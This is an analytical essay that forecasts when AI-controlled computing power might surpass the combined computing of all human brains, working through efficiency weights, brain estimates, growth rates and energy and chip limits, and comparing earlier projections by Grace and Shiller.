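About 8.3 billion people were alive in 2026, so the human side totals about 8.3 billion brain-equivalents if everyone counts in full. There are arguments for using a lower total.

About 30% of people are under 18. A forecaster who leaves them out because they are still learning would also have to leave out the chips that are training models, which could easily make up a larger share of machine computing power.

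Sleep is a similar case. The machine total excludes idle time, and people are awake for only about two-thirds of the day, but neurons keep firing during sleep, so a sleeping brain is not equivalent to an idle chip. Hanson expects most emulated workers to be copies that work for eight hours and then end, because a copy that also rests for 16 hours needs three times as much hardware per hour of work. Excluding all rest for biological people, by counting them only during an eight-hour working day, would cut the human total to a third.

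One could also count only the cortex, the part of the brain that does the thinking. It has about a fifth of the brain's neurons, and most of the others are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The cortex's share of B is probably higher than a fifth, because B depends mainly on synapses, and most cerebellar neurons receive only a few.

| What counts on the human side | Brain-equivalents | Crossover date moves earlier by |
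|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at all hours, with the whole brain | 8.3 billion | – |
| Adults only | 5.8 billion | 0.4 years |
| Waking hours only | 5.5 billion | 0.4 years |
| The cortex only, by number of neurons | 1.7 billion | 1.8 years |
| Adults' cortices during waking hours | 0.8 billion | 2.6 years |

The last column assumes that the computing power AI controls grows 2.5-fold a year. Together, the three cuts change the total by a factor of about 11, far less than the uncertainty in B. The simplest choice is to count everyone's whole brain at all hours. This matches Hanson and Fox's phrase "ordinary biological humans" and doesn't require a theory of which brain cells contribute to thought.

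### Whether people's computers count for people

Putting the computers that people direct on the human side has a much larger effect. Let H be the computing power of all human brains, M the useful work that all machines do, and s the share of M that AI controls. To keep the comparison simple, give every operation the same weight. If the human side consists of brains alone, AI passes it when:

s × M > H, or s > H ÷ M

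If people also get credit for the machines they direct, and every machine belongs to one side or the other, AI passes them when:

s × M > H + (1 − s) × M, or s > ½ + H ÷ (2 × M)

| Machine work compared with all human brains | Share AI must control to pass brains alone | Share AI must control to pass brains and people's machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 75% |
| 10 times | 10% | 55% |
| 100 times | 1% | 50.5% |

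As machine computing power grows, the share of it that AI must control to exceed human brains alone falls towards zero, but the share it must control to exceed people's brains and machines combined never falls below half. Suppose machines have ten times the computing power of all human brains, and AI controls 26% of the machine total. AI then has 2.6 times the computing power of the brains, so it exceeds them. But people have their brains plus the other 74% of the machine total, which is 8.4 times the computing power of the brains alone and more than three times as much as AI has.

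R counts only brains on the human side, so anyone who gives a date calculated from it should also give the wider threshold, which requires AI to control most of the machines too.

### People with implants or constant AI help

Someone with a brain implant is still a biological person, so their brain belongs in the human total. The implant's chip is no different in principle from a phone. If the person decides what the chip does, it counts for people on the wider reading and for neither side on the narrower one. If a general AI system running on the chip decides what it does, it counts for AI, even though it is inside the person's skull.

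Implants that replace brain tissue are harder to classify. Hanson told Horgan that an emulation is an artificial system that replaces the signal-processing function of a brain. By that definition, a person who has had a tenth of their brain replaced is a tenth of the way to being an emulation. A forecaster could count such a person as one-tenth machine and nine-tenths human, though nobody would have much idea how to measure the fraction replaced.

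Constant AI help raises the same problem without surgery, and for far more people. A manager who approves every proposal from an AI assistant without reading it is making the decisions only formally. One rough test of control is how often people reject or change what the AI proposes, but a low rate could also mean that the proposals are good.

If a billion people depended on AI to this extent and a forecaster stopped counting them as ordinary humans, the human total would fall by only 12%. Counting the machines they nominally direct as controlled by AI could matter much more. In the example above, AI controls 26% of the machines. If another 30% of all machines moved from people to AI, AI would have 5.6 units and people would have 5.4, so AI would be ahead on the wider count too.

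## How to count inefficient computing

Knowing which chips AI controls is not enough to determine how much thinking those chips do. If a system uses a thousand times as many operations as a brain to think one person's thoughts, it would count as a thousand people in an unweighted tally of operations. The efficiency weight w is meant to correct this, but it can be set in several ways, which give very different results.

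### Errors in both directions

Brain emulations are the clearest case of overcounting. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of a brain's individual firing neurons would need 10^18 FLOP/s. Running at normal speed, it would do the thinking of one person, but with B at 10^15 FLOP/s it would count as 1,000 brains. About 8.3 million such emulations would count as equal to all 8.3 billion living people.

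With language models the error goes the other way. Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters, which are the stored numbers it uses for any one token. Each takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so writing 50 tokens a second takes:

2 × (49 × 10^9) × 50 ≈ 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That is 0.005 of a brain. The formula leaves out the work of relating each new word to the earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. The discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts 50 tokens at about 20 words, while a fast typist writes about one word a second.

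Only the active parameters belong in this sum. Many recent models divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what language models cost to use, describes a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This cuts the operations per token 18-fold without a matching loss of quality.

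The speed of one stream of text is also a poor measure of how much a chip is doing. A graphics chip needs about 100 microseconds to do a large matrix multiplication efficiently, and a typical language model needs about 200 of them in a row for each token. That makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second, however powerful the chip is. But the chip can work on many other streams during the same 20 milliseconds. An H100 at full load, which counts as one brain-equivalent, can do enough arithmetic to run 200 copies of the Mistral model. Together they would write 4,000 words a second if memory could keep up.

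A plain count of computing power gives one running emulation the same weight as 200,000 running copies of the language model. This favours Hanson, who bet Fox that emulations will hold most of AI's computing power at the crossover, because emulations count for more the more computing power they waste.

### Counting DNA copying

The astronomer Greg Laughlin takes raw counting to its extreme in a blog post, *the singularity* (2025), which compares all artificial computing with the copying of DNA. He assumes that living things produce 10^18 grams of new cells a year, that a cell weighs a billionth of a gram, and that each cell division copies a billion base pairs (the letters of DNA) at about 10 bit operations each. That gives 10^37 bit operations a year, or about 3 × 10^29 per second.

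He guesses that the world's computers, including phones, are equivalent to 30 million H100s. At 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s each and 100 bit operations per FLOP, they perform 6 × 10^24 bit operations per second. The biosphere performs 50,000 times as many.

His figures for machines are rough. The H100 figure is about twice the chip's ordinary 16-bit rate, and a textbook 16-bit multiplier needs about 730 gate operations, not 100. Correcting both would cut the biosphere's lead to a factor of about 14,000 without changing anything important.

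At 100 bit operations per FLOP and B of 10^15, all human brains together perform about 8 × 10^26 bit operations per second. Dividing cells perform about 360 times as many. If dominance depended only on the number of operations, bacteria and other microbes would be far ahead of people, and always would have been.

Laughlin's count is reasonable for his purpose of measuring how much computation a planet does. The dominance ratio excludes DNA copying because g is zero for cells, which are not generally intelligent. But g depends only on whether an operation belongs to a general intelligence, so it is the same for an emulation that wastes 99.9% of its operations as for one that wastes none.

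### Five ways to set the weight

Two more cases help test the possible weights. In the first, somebody leaves a single copy of a general-purpose AI running a loop that keeps an H100 fully busy but never produces anything. A utilisation meter would record this chip as working. In the second, the Mistral model writes 1,000 answers to a question at once, keeps one and deletes the rest.

The table gives each case in brain-equivalents, or the nearest thing to them, under five ways of counting.

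| Way of counting | Emulation | Language model | Idle loop | 1,000 answers, one kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw operations | 1,000 | 0.005 | 1 | 5 |
| Operations the best known method would need | 1,000, until someone finds a cheaper method | 0.005 or less | 0 | 0.005 to 5 |
| Number of minds times speed | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 or 20,000 |
| Output in human workers | 1 | 0 to 20, depending on the job | 0 | 0 to 20, or more if the answer is better |
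| Energy | 35,000 | 0.18 | 35 | 175 |

If we count **raw operations**, w is always 1. The forecaster needs only the number of chips, their speed and how busy they are, all of which an outsider can estimate. Someone could run idle loops to make AI look dominant, but chips and electricity are expensive, so nobody is likely to run enough of them to change the world total. Ordinary waste is a bigger problem, because a company with plenty of chips has less reason to write efficient software.

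The **best known method** weight is the fewest operations any known method would need for the same result, divided by the number actually used. The idle loop gets a weight of zero, because producing nothing takes no operations. The weight is less useful for the emulation. If no other software can do everything the emulated person can do, the emulation is itself the best known method and still counts as 1,000 brains. The weight also can't exceed 1, so it never corrects the undercount of the language model.

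The deleted answers are harder to judge. If the first answer would have done just as well, the other 999 were wasted and the system should count as 0.005. But writing many answers and choosing among them can find one that a single attempt would miss. Chess programs worked this way in 1997. On an ordinary PC, they could match the best human players only if they had far more time to search. People also discard most of the ideas that occur to them, and the computing behind those ideas still counts toward the brain's total.

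Whoever applies this weight has to know the most efficient method, but AI companies keep their best methods secret. A company could hide an efficient method so that its less efficient systems kept their full weight. Publishing the method would lower the count for everyone still using older software.

One method is to multiply the number of minds by their speed. An emulation at normal speed counts as one, and one at a thousand times normal speed counts as a thousand. That seems right, and it doesn't depend on how wasteful the emulation is. For language models, though, nobody has a good rule for what counts as one mind. If a model writes 1,000 answers, they could be the drafts of one mind or the work of 1,000 minds, and an operator could multiply the total by opening more conversations.

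Speed is ambiguous too. The Mistral model writes about 20 times as fast as a person types, but computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people do. A developer can also speed up a model by removing layers, which usually makes it worse, so a worse model could score higher on this count. The idle loop counts as one mind, which is at least consistent, since a person staring at a wall also counts as one.

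**Measuring output in human workers** comes closest to what people worry about, because it counts what the systems get done. It requires comparing AI with people on a realistic range of jobs, which is difficult. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. The scale predicts fairly well the length of task each model can complete, measured by the time people need for it. It does not measure how many workers a model replaces, and two weak models are not equivalent to one strong model.

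A single number also doesn't show differences between jobs. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. Anyone choosing the jobs could pick those that AI does well or badly, and developers could train their models for whatever test the forecaster used.

The count also depends on who gets credit for joint work. Some Anthropic staff felt about 12 times as productive with AI. One could credit the AI with eleven extra workers per person, or with none if it would have achieved little without them.

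**Energy or cost.** An H100 draws 700 watts and a brain about 20. The emulation would need 1,000 H100s, which draw 700 kilowatts, as much as 35,000 brains. Power is easy to meter, but this method gives less efficient hardware a higher count. If an operator moved the emulation to chips that use half the energy, its count would halve even though it would be thinking the same thoughts.

Worldwide, machines look much closer to human brains when measured by energy use than by operations. All human brains together run on about 166 gigawatts, and data centres drew an average of 47 gigawatts in 2024, or 28% as much. The AI chips running at the end of 2025 had only about 0.2% of the brains' operations per second.

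In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued from energy use that thinking computers were a long way off. He wrote that a computer with a brain's abilities would need more than 10 terawatts, and that at the current rate of improvement, computers would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, could not tell which estimate of the brain's computing power Krauss had used. He divided the 10 terawatts by the average energy computers used per operation and got 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is higher than most estimates for the brain. If each operation is a 16-bit FLOP, NVIDIA's H100s, introduced seven years after Krauss wrote, could do that many on about 280 megawatts, 1/36,000 of Krauss's figure.

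Price is no steadier as a measure. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold. A count based on price would therefore show AI shrinking if the forecaster priced a fixed ability, but growing if the forecaster priced the best model available. Companies can also sell below cost, which would make their systems count for less.

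### Why the weight moves

Any weight that compares a system with other software goes out of date as software improves. AI researchers already make a similar adjustment with "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains as the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better software. If a new method needs a tenth of the training computation to reach the same ability, 10^24 FLOPs used with it count as 10^25 with the old one.

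The size of the yearly gain is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated it by assuming that a model's capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of its training computation, plus a term for the quality of its algorithms and data:

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

They found k by comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families. The models in each family were trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

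The result depends heavily on k. One Llama family implies a factor of 4, another implies a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI, got higher numbers with a simpler method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes several scores on a combined benchmark. For each score, it finds the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The computation needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by the median of these lines, or about 60-fold by a weighted average. After allowing for other evidence, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with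 an 80% chance of a fall between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Those lines range from about a 2-fold yearly fall at one score to a 30,000-fold fall at another. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had caused the high average. When the post's author removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks.

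MIRI's number measures the speed of catching up, or how quickly others can repeat what somebody has already done. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a strong model can produce training data for smaller ones. DistilBERT, an early model trained by imitating a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training computation. Catching up is the right comparison for the best-known-method weight, which depends on how little computation anyone now needs to produce an old result.

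But these figures mostly cover training, and w also has to cover systems answering questions or doing work. There is less evidence on running costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better software cut the price of running openly available models by a factor of 3.22 a year for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. The paper cautions that the estimate comes from few benchmarks and few models over a short period.

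| Source | What falls | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training computation for a fixed capability | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Training computation needed to catch up | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI | All training computation for a fixed capability | 10 | 2–50 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Running price for a fixed score, with hardware gains removed | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |

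The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range for training, 2- to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's figure is one researcher's best guess, and the same article notes that it looks strange over a longer period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's software a million times as efficient, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Better training data may account for much of the difference.

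If the weight is tied to the best known method, even the lowest central figure in the table is enough to reverse a past crossover. Suppose that at the end of 2030 AI controls 1.5 times as many operations per second as all human brains, and runs the best software of the day. The weight is 1, so R is 1.5 and the crossover has happened. A year later, somebody finds a way to get the same results with a third of the operations. A forecaster who recalculates R for 2030 using the new method as the standard gets 0.5, which is below the crossover, even though the machines of 2030 haven't changed. With a sixfold gain, R would fall to 0.25.

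The obvious remedy is to fix the comparison at one date, as economists do when they measure output in the prices of one year. A forecaster could compare every system with the best methods known at the end of 2025. New software would then raise w above 1 instead of lowering the weight of old systems. If installed computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and running efficiency 3.2-fold, weighted computing power would grow 8-fold a year. It would grow tenfold in 1.1 years, compared with 2.5 years without the efficiency gains.

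Even with the date fixed, the count depends on the reference method more than one might expect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with older and newer methods to find the source of the gains. Most individual improvements saved less than half the computation. Combining several improvements, including the move from an older type of network called an LSTM to the transformer (the type behind current language models), reduced computation by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

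The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress can look exponential against one reference method and be zero against another. A forecaster who set w by comparison with LSTMs would see efficiency rise whenever companies trained larger transformers, even if nobody had invented anything.

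Epoch AI points out a weakness in this evidence. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOPs, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 10^23. If the trend changes between those scales, the effect of scale could be much smaller. Still, a single yearly factor for software progress is clearly a simplification, and carrying one forward for decades would be unwise.

### Whether the brain tells us what machines need

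Weighting computing by comparison with the brain assumes that the brain's operations are a useful measure for machines. Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that they are not. His main example is Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to match people, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AI still did not match people.

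Yudkowsky says the computing power needed for AI falls as people learn more about building it, and the amount needed in a given year can't be inferred from biology. He compares forecasting AI from the number of operations a brain performs to forecasting it from the energy a brain uses. A brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy very differently from brains, and he expects them to use operations just as differently.

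He is also confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations than a brain usefully performs. One of his reasons is that neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so anything a person does in about a second can take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing many things at once. A fast processor can do a thousand parallel steps one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't always do a thousand sequential steps at once, because some steps need the result of the one before. A spreadsheet program running at 100 steps a second might need a billion processors to do what one ordinary chip does.

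Precision gives machines a similar advantage, since transistors can add two 16-bit numbers exactly, which would be hard with noisy synapses. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy. He also thinks evolution has had even less time to improve the software for general intelligence than to improve the cells that run it.

Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Brain Efficiency*, replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that this misjudges both the hardware and the software. On energy, he says Yudkowsky treats a synapse as a simple switch, but its analog multiplication takes many thousands of charge carriers. Cannell estimates that each carrier uses close to the minimum energy, and that the brain's wiring needs about as much power as its synapses. That would put the brain within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

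Cannell also responds to the argument about speed. A designer with 10 watts can build either a slow machine with an enormous memory or a fast one with a tiny memory, and he thinks the slow one is more powerful because learning depends on storing a lot of experience. Running a brain-sized circuit at a million steps a second would take about 10 kilowatts. At a billion steps a second, it would take about 10 megawatts, enough to make something the size of a brain hotter than the surface of the Sun.

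As for software, Cannell believes that intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning method and a great deal of training. He estimates that a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 FLOPs of learning in its first 30 years, and says that artificial networks trained with that much computation already have much, but not all, of human intelligence. If so, w should be near 1 for systems that learn as brains do. He also says the brain learns better from little data. By his estimate, GPT-3 trained on about 50 times as much text as a person's thoughts would fill in a lifetime, and GPT-4 on perhaps 1,000 times as much.

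Several people who commented on Cannell's post said that efficiency didn't matter. They argued that even if the brain is close to the physical limit, AI developers can still build a machine the size of a factory, and that society uses most of its energy for things other than brains. One compared the brain to a bird, which may use less energy per mile than a jet but can't carry passengers. This objection is correct for the dominance ratio, because R measures total computing power. If the brain were at the physical limit, each brain-equivalent would be expensive to build, but the number built would not be capped.

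Much of the disagreement is also about energy use, while w is about how much thinking each operation yields. Even if Cannell is right about the brain's energy use, the best software could still need far fewer operations than a brain. *Brain Efficiency* does not directly address software, and Cannell's later argument on software rests on the success of large networks. That success shows that brain-like amounts of training are enough, but not that they are necessary. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on that point, but it doesn't justify his confidence that machines need less, since he offers no system that does everything a brain does with fewer operations.

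The language model is a partial test of computing efficiency. It writes 20 times as fast as a person with 0.005 of a brain's computing power, so it produces 4,000 times as many words per operation. But while a person types, their brain is also handling sight, breathing, posture and unrelated thoughts, and their words may be better than the model's.

### Whether to discount the brain as well

If we exclude machine operations that contribute nothing to thought, it seems fair to exclude such operations in brains too. A person's brain also controls the body, and it may use many neurons to carry a signal that a reliable circuit could carry with a few.

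Some discount is easy to justify in the comparison with the language model. If language and general concepts take about 10^13 FLOP/s, or 1% of B, as Byrnes assumes, the model's advantage in words per operation falls from 4,000 times to 40 times.

It is hard to decide where to stop. Sandberg mentions a model of neurons in which each signal amounts to about one irreversible yes-or-no decision. In that model, 10^11 neurons firing about once a second would make 10^11 decisions a second, a ten-thousandth of B. He also mentions that some people regard only conscious thought as important, and put it at 40 bits a second or less. Each of these numbers describes something real about the brain, and a forecaster could choose any of them to make people look weaker.

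Applying the best-known-method weight to people gives absurd results. Sandberg points out that a computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour. A good sorting program makes about 10,000 comparisons. A brain running at 10^15 operations per second performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so less than a trillionth of the person's computing would count. Most people who do arithmetic, filing or bookkeeping for a living would add almost nothing to the human total.

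B covers only enough operations to match a brain, so subtracting more for redundancy would deduct it twice. B does include body control, because matching a whole brain includes running a body. But a forecaster who subtracted body control from B would also have to subtract, from the machine total, the computing that controls robots' movements and manages data centres.

It is simpler to leave the whole brain in B, use w = 1 for the main forecast, and test how much other weights would change the date. An AI population of emulations that each need 10^18 FLOP/s would have a weight of 0.001. If the computing power AI controls grows 2.5-fold a year, that weight delays the crossover date by 7.5 years. A weight of 40, which assumes language models use operations as efficiently in all their work as in writing, makes it 4 years earlier.

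## When machines would pass the total of human brains

With w set to 1 for the main forecast, every term in the dominance ratio has an estimate or at least an assumption behind it, so a forecaster can work out a date. If installed computing power starts at M and grows G-fold each year, it reaches M × G^t after t years. Machines draw level with human brains when:

M × G^t = N × B

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the waiting time in years:

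t = ln(N × B ÷ M) ÷ ln G

The table below sets M at 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which AI chips could perform at the end of 2025, and N at 8.3 billion people. If B is 10^15, all human brains together supply 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is 519 times M. If M grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches that total in ln 519 ÷ ln 2.5, or 6.8 years, which is late in 2032.

That raw count treats every AI chip as fully busy, running general intelligence and under AI's own control. A weighted count multiplies M by utilisation (u), general-intelligence share (g), control share (c) and an efficiency weight (w). Only their values on the crossover date matter, so c can be close to zero today if it has risen by then. The weighted columns use 0.3 for u, 0.5 for g, 0.1 for c and 1 for w. The value for c is a guess with no data behind it. Together the factors come to 0.015, so AI needs about 67 times as much hardware to reach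 the crossover as in the raw count.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Raw, 2.5-fold growth | Raw, 2-fold growth | Weighted, 2.5-fold growth | Weighted, 2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 10^15 | 2032 | 2035 | 2037 | 2041 |
| 10^17 | 2037 | 2041 | 2042 | 2047 |
| 10^21 | 2047 | 2054 | 2052 | 2061 |

At 2.5-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in any one factor, whether the brain estimate, the chip count or the control share, moves the date by ln 10 ÷ ln 2.5, or 2.5 years.

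Other published growth rates give similar dates for the raw count at B = 10^15. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which would put the crossover in 2033. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how long treaties restraining AI could last, assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months, which would put it in 2030.

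All these dates assume that growth continues at the same rate until the crossover. For the later ones, that is a lot to assume.

### How much power the crossover would take

Energy use is a good test of the table. At the 10^12 FLOP per joule that Sharma assumed, supplying 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP/s would take 8.3 × 10^12 watts, or 8.3 terawatts, compared with about 0.17 terawatts for the brains themselves. The machines would need about 40% of all the power people use today, and 2.4 times the world's electricity supply, which *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) puts at about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year. If B were 10^16, they would need four times the power people now use for everything.

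Chips will be more efficient by the time of the crossover, though. Shiller puts the gain at about 40% a year, and Epoch AI's records for the largest single data centre imply nearly the same rate. The record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months and the record for power capacity every ten. Computing capacity therefore grew 3.3-fold a year and power capacity 2.3-fold, so the computing done per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year.

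If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency 1.4-fold, electricity use grows 1.8-fold. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) puts the power demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts. The calculation below doubles that to cover the rest of the data centres' equipment, and so starts from 20 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

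| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Raw crossover at 2.5-fold growth | Power needed at 10^12 FLOP per joule (terawatts) | Power needed if efficiency rises 40% a year (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2027 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 10^15 | 2032 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| 10^17 | 2037 | 830 | 19 |
| 10^21 | 2047 | 8.3 million | 6,500 |

At B = 10^15, the raw crossover would take 1 terawatt, or about 30% of today's electricity. Building that much in seven years would be an enormous project, but it would break no physical limit. The weighted crossover in 2037 is much harder to believe. It needs 67 times as much hardware, which even with nearly five more years of efficiency gains would draw 15 terawatts at full load, or three-quarters of the power people use today for all purposes.

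The bottom row's 10^21 FLOP/s per person is unattainable with anything like current technology. Supplying it within today's total power use would require chips that perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per joule. A textbook FP16 multiplier running at the Landauer limit would perform only slightly more. The formula gives 2047 for this row, but that date is not a forecast.

Current building plans also fall well short of the trend. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) totals companies' disclosed expansion plans at 48.5 gigawatts of AI-oriented data centres by 2030, up from 13.8 gigawatts in 2024. The United States would have 73% of that capacity. To stay on the 2.5-fold trend with efficiency rising 40% a year, AI would need about 360 gigawatts by the end of 2030. If companies built only what they have disclosed, efficiency would have to double every year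 to stay on the trend. If efficiency rose 40% a year instead, the world would have about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP/s by the end of 2030, or 210 million brain-equivalents, compared with 1.6 billion on the trend.

Disclosed plans probably understate what companies will build. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so companies don't need to announce much of their 2030 capacity yet. Still, a sevenfold gap is a lot for unannounced projects to fill.

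### Chips, memory and money

An AI chip package combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, reports that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

AI companies can get more logic dies by outbidding phone and computer makers, but other buyers use so little of the packaging and memory that more of either has to come from new factories. Logic could run short later. If better designs make each chip 1.6 times as fast every year, as in the largest AI systems, 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power still requires about 1.6 times as many chips each year. Starting from 12% of the 2025 supply, AI would use as much advanced logic as that whole supply by about mid-2030.

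Memory may be the tightest constraint. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which controls the memory maker SK hynix. He expected the memory shortage to last until 2030 and capacity to double in five years. If the trend continued, AI computing power would grow 98-fold over five years. Chips would then have to do about 49 times as much arithmetic for each unit of memory capacity, unless AI got a much larger share of the memory or manufacturers expanded faster than Chey expected. Many AI systems already spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so FLOP/s added this way would do less useful work.

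The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more optimistic. It concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, even though a chip factory takes three to five years to build. It estimates that chip production could support training runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by then, while current growth requires only 10,000 times. But this finding is about the largest training runs, and it rests partly on the leading companies' ability to take a bigger share of existing chips, which lets them train bigger models without increasing M.

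Money is also a limit, though perhaps not an immediate one. Epoch AI reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth at the frontier.

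Suppose growth stays at 2.5-fold until the end of 2030, and spending on chips then stays flat while each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. At B = 10^15, the raw crossover moves from 2032 to 2034, and the weighted crossover moves from 2037 to 2049, even if no chip wears out. A slowdown delays the crossover far more when the threshold is still a long way off, so the weighted dates in the first table are much less secure than the raw ones.

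### What AI Impacts projected in 2016

Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, estimated how many human brains' worth of AI a superintelligence would get if it stole the world's computers to run its own software. She divided AI Impacts' range for the world's computing power in 2015 by the estimates AI Impacts had collected of the human brain's computing power, which had a median of 10^18 FLOP/s.

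Even the most favourable combination gave fewer than 100 million brains, around 1% of the world's population. The median brain estimate gave between a few hundred and 1,500 brains. Grace compared this with the extra staff that a company like Facebook could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year. That would be remarkable to own, but it wouldn't outweigh everything else going on in the world.

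She then projected the total forward, using a default growth rate of 25% a year and a high rate of 86%, which she didn't think could last. With the median brain estimate and default growth, machine computing power did not match the total for all human brains within 50 years. Putting her larger hardware figure into the formula gives a crossover in about 2085.

One range based on AI Impacts' figures runs from about 2015 to the end of the 22nd century. The formula gives a narrower range from the same inputs, from about 2024 to about 2166. The earliest date comes from the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, the highest estimate of hardware and 86% growth. The latest comes from the highest brain estimate, the lowest hardware estimate and 25% growth.

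The hardware projection has held up better than one might expect. At 25% growth a year, AI Impacts' upper figure for 2015 would have reached 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s by the end of 2025. The AI chips in service by then could do 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s, though this is their FP16 speed, which overstates their advantage over older hardware. The assumed growth rate has held up less well. AI chips were a small part of the world's hardware in 2015, so their rapid growth had little effect on the total. They now provide so much of the world's computing power that their 2.5-fold growth largely determines how fast the total grows, and that rate is well above the 86% that Grace thought unsustainable.

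Grace's brain estimate, B, also delays the date. Lowering it from 10^18 to 10^15 brings her default crossover forward by 31 years, to about 2054. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the same change moves the date by only 7.5 years, so faster growth has made the disagreement about brains less important. Grace called her projections very sketchy but preferred them to having none.

### Shiller's estimate of digital minds

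In January 2026, Derek Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asked how many "digital minds" would exist between then and 2050. He defines them by five observable traits, each scored from 1 to 3: consistent goals, a stable personality, an ability to act in an environment, a capacity to learn, and general intelligence. He squares the total and divides by 225 to get a degree of "mindedness", so a system that scores 10 counts about twice as much as one that scores 7. This test is looser than human-level general intelligence, because a fairly unintelligent system with a strong personality could pass it.

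Shiller makes two separate estimates, one from demand and one from the supply of chips.

#### Demand

The demand model treats each possible product separately, from AI friends and tutors to robot nannies, office workers and the inhabitants of simulated worlds. For each, Shiller guesses when a workable product will appear, how many people might want one, how fast sales will grow and where they will level off. He also guesses what share of the products will have minds by his definition. He gives each guess as a range, and a computer draws values from the ranges many times to produce a spread of outcomes.

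He gives even odds that nobody ever makes a good robot pet. If somebody does, he expects it to arrive between about 2028 and 2032. He puts the market at 5 to 25% of the world's pet owners. Between 0.25 and 2% of them would buy at first, and that share would eventually level off at 10 to 30%.

| Year | Median | Mean | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
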